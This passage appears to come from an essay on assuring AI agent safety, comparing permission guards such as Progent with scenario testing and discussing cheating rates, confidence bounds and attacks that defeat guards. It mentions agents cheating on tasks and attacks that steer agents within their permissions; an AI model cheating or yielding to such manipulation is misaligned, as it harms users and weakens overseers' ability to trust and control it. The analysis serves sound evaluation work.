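Agents can also cause harm without calling a tool. If the agent recommends a bad investment and the user buys it, no payment rule applies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for leaving text outputs unprotected and for guarantees that depend on policies people can easily get wrong. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading an agent to choose one legitimate product over another.

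### What scenario tests can show

Testing can cover outcomes that nobody knows how to express as a rule. A tester sets up a realistic task, runs the agent on it many times, and judges the results. This requires only access to the API and a safe copy of the agent's environment.

Suppose a tester runs an agent 100 times in each of 25 scenarios and catches it cheating in 20 of the 2,500 runs, a rate of 0.8%. Someone choosing between models could compare such rates, especially if their own tasks resemble the scenarios.

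Even a 0.8% rate of cheating is high for an agent that works all day. If each task had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one case in 100 tasks would be 55%. A rule that forbids a particular call reduces the rate of that call to zero, provided the guard works and sees every call. No amount of testing can establish that the rate is zero.

An average over scenarios can also hide where the failures occur. All 20 cases might come from one scenario. The agent would then cheat 20% of the time on that kind of task, and the average would badly mislead a user who needed it mainly for such work. The 95% interval for the average, about 0.5% to 1.2%, is valid only if the 2,500 runs were independent and drawn from the same mix of tasks as real use.

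Repeating the same scenarios doesn't show how the agent behaves in others. Suppose a tester picked 25 kinds of task at random and the agent never cheated on any of them, however often the tester repeated them. The agent could still cheat on up to 11% of all kinds of task, by the calculation for a record with no failures. This limit holds only if the tasks are chosen at random, but testers usually pick scenarios that seem important or likely to reveal problems. The rates also don't measure harm, since one case of cheating may waste a few minutes and another may destroy a company's records.

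Benchmarks for guards have the same limitation. Progent's 1.0% is the success rate of the attacks in AgentDojo, and real attackers can try others. Shi and colleagues tested three kinds of attack designed to defeat Progent and found that the success rate rose only slightly. This is reassuring, but it doesn't put an upper limit on how successful future attacks could be.

A provider can replace the model behind an API at any time. The payment rule still holds after such a change, but the measured rates are out of date. Adding a guard can also change those rates. Ray points out that blocking an action affects what the agent proposes next, so recordings of an unguarded agent may not predict how a guarded one will behave. A tester therefore has to rerun the agent with the guard in place and count both violations and unfinished tasks.
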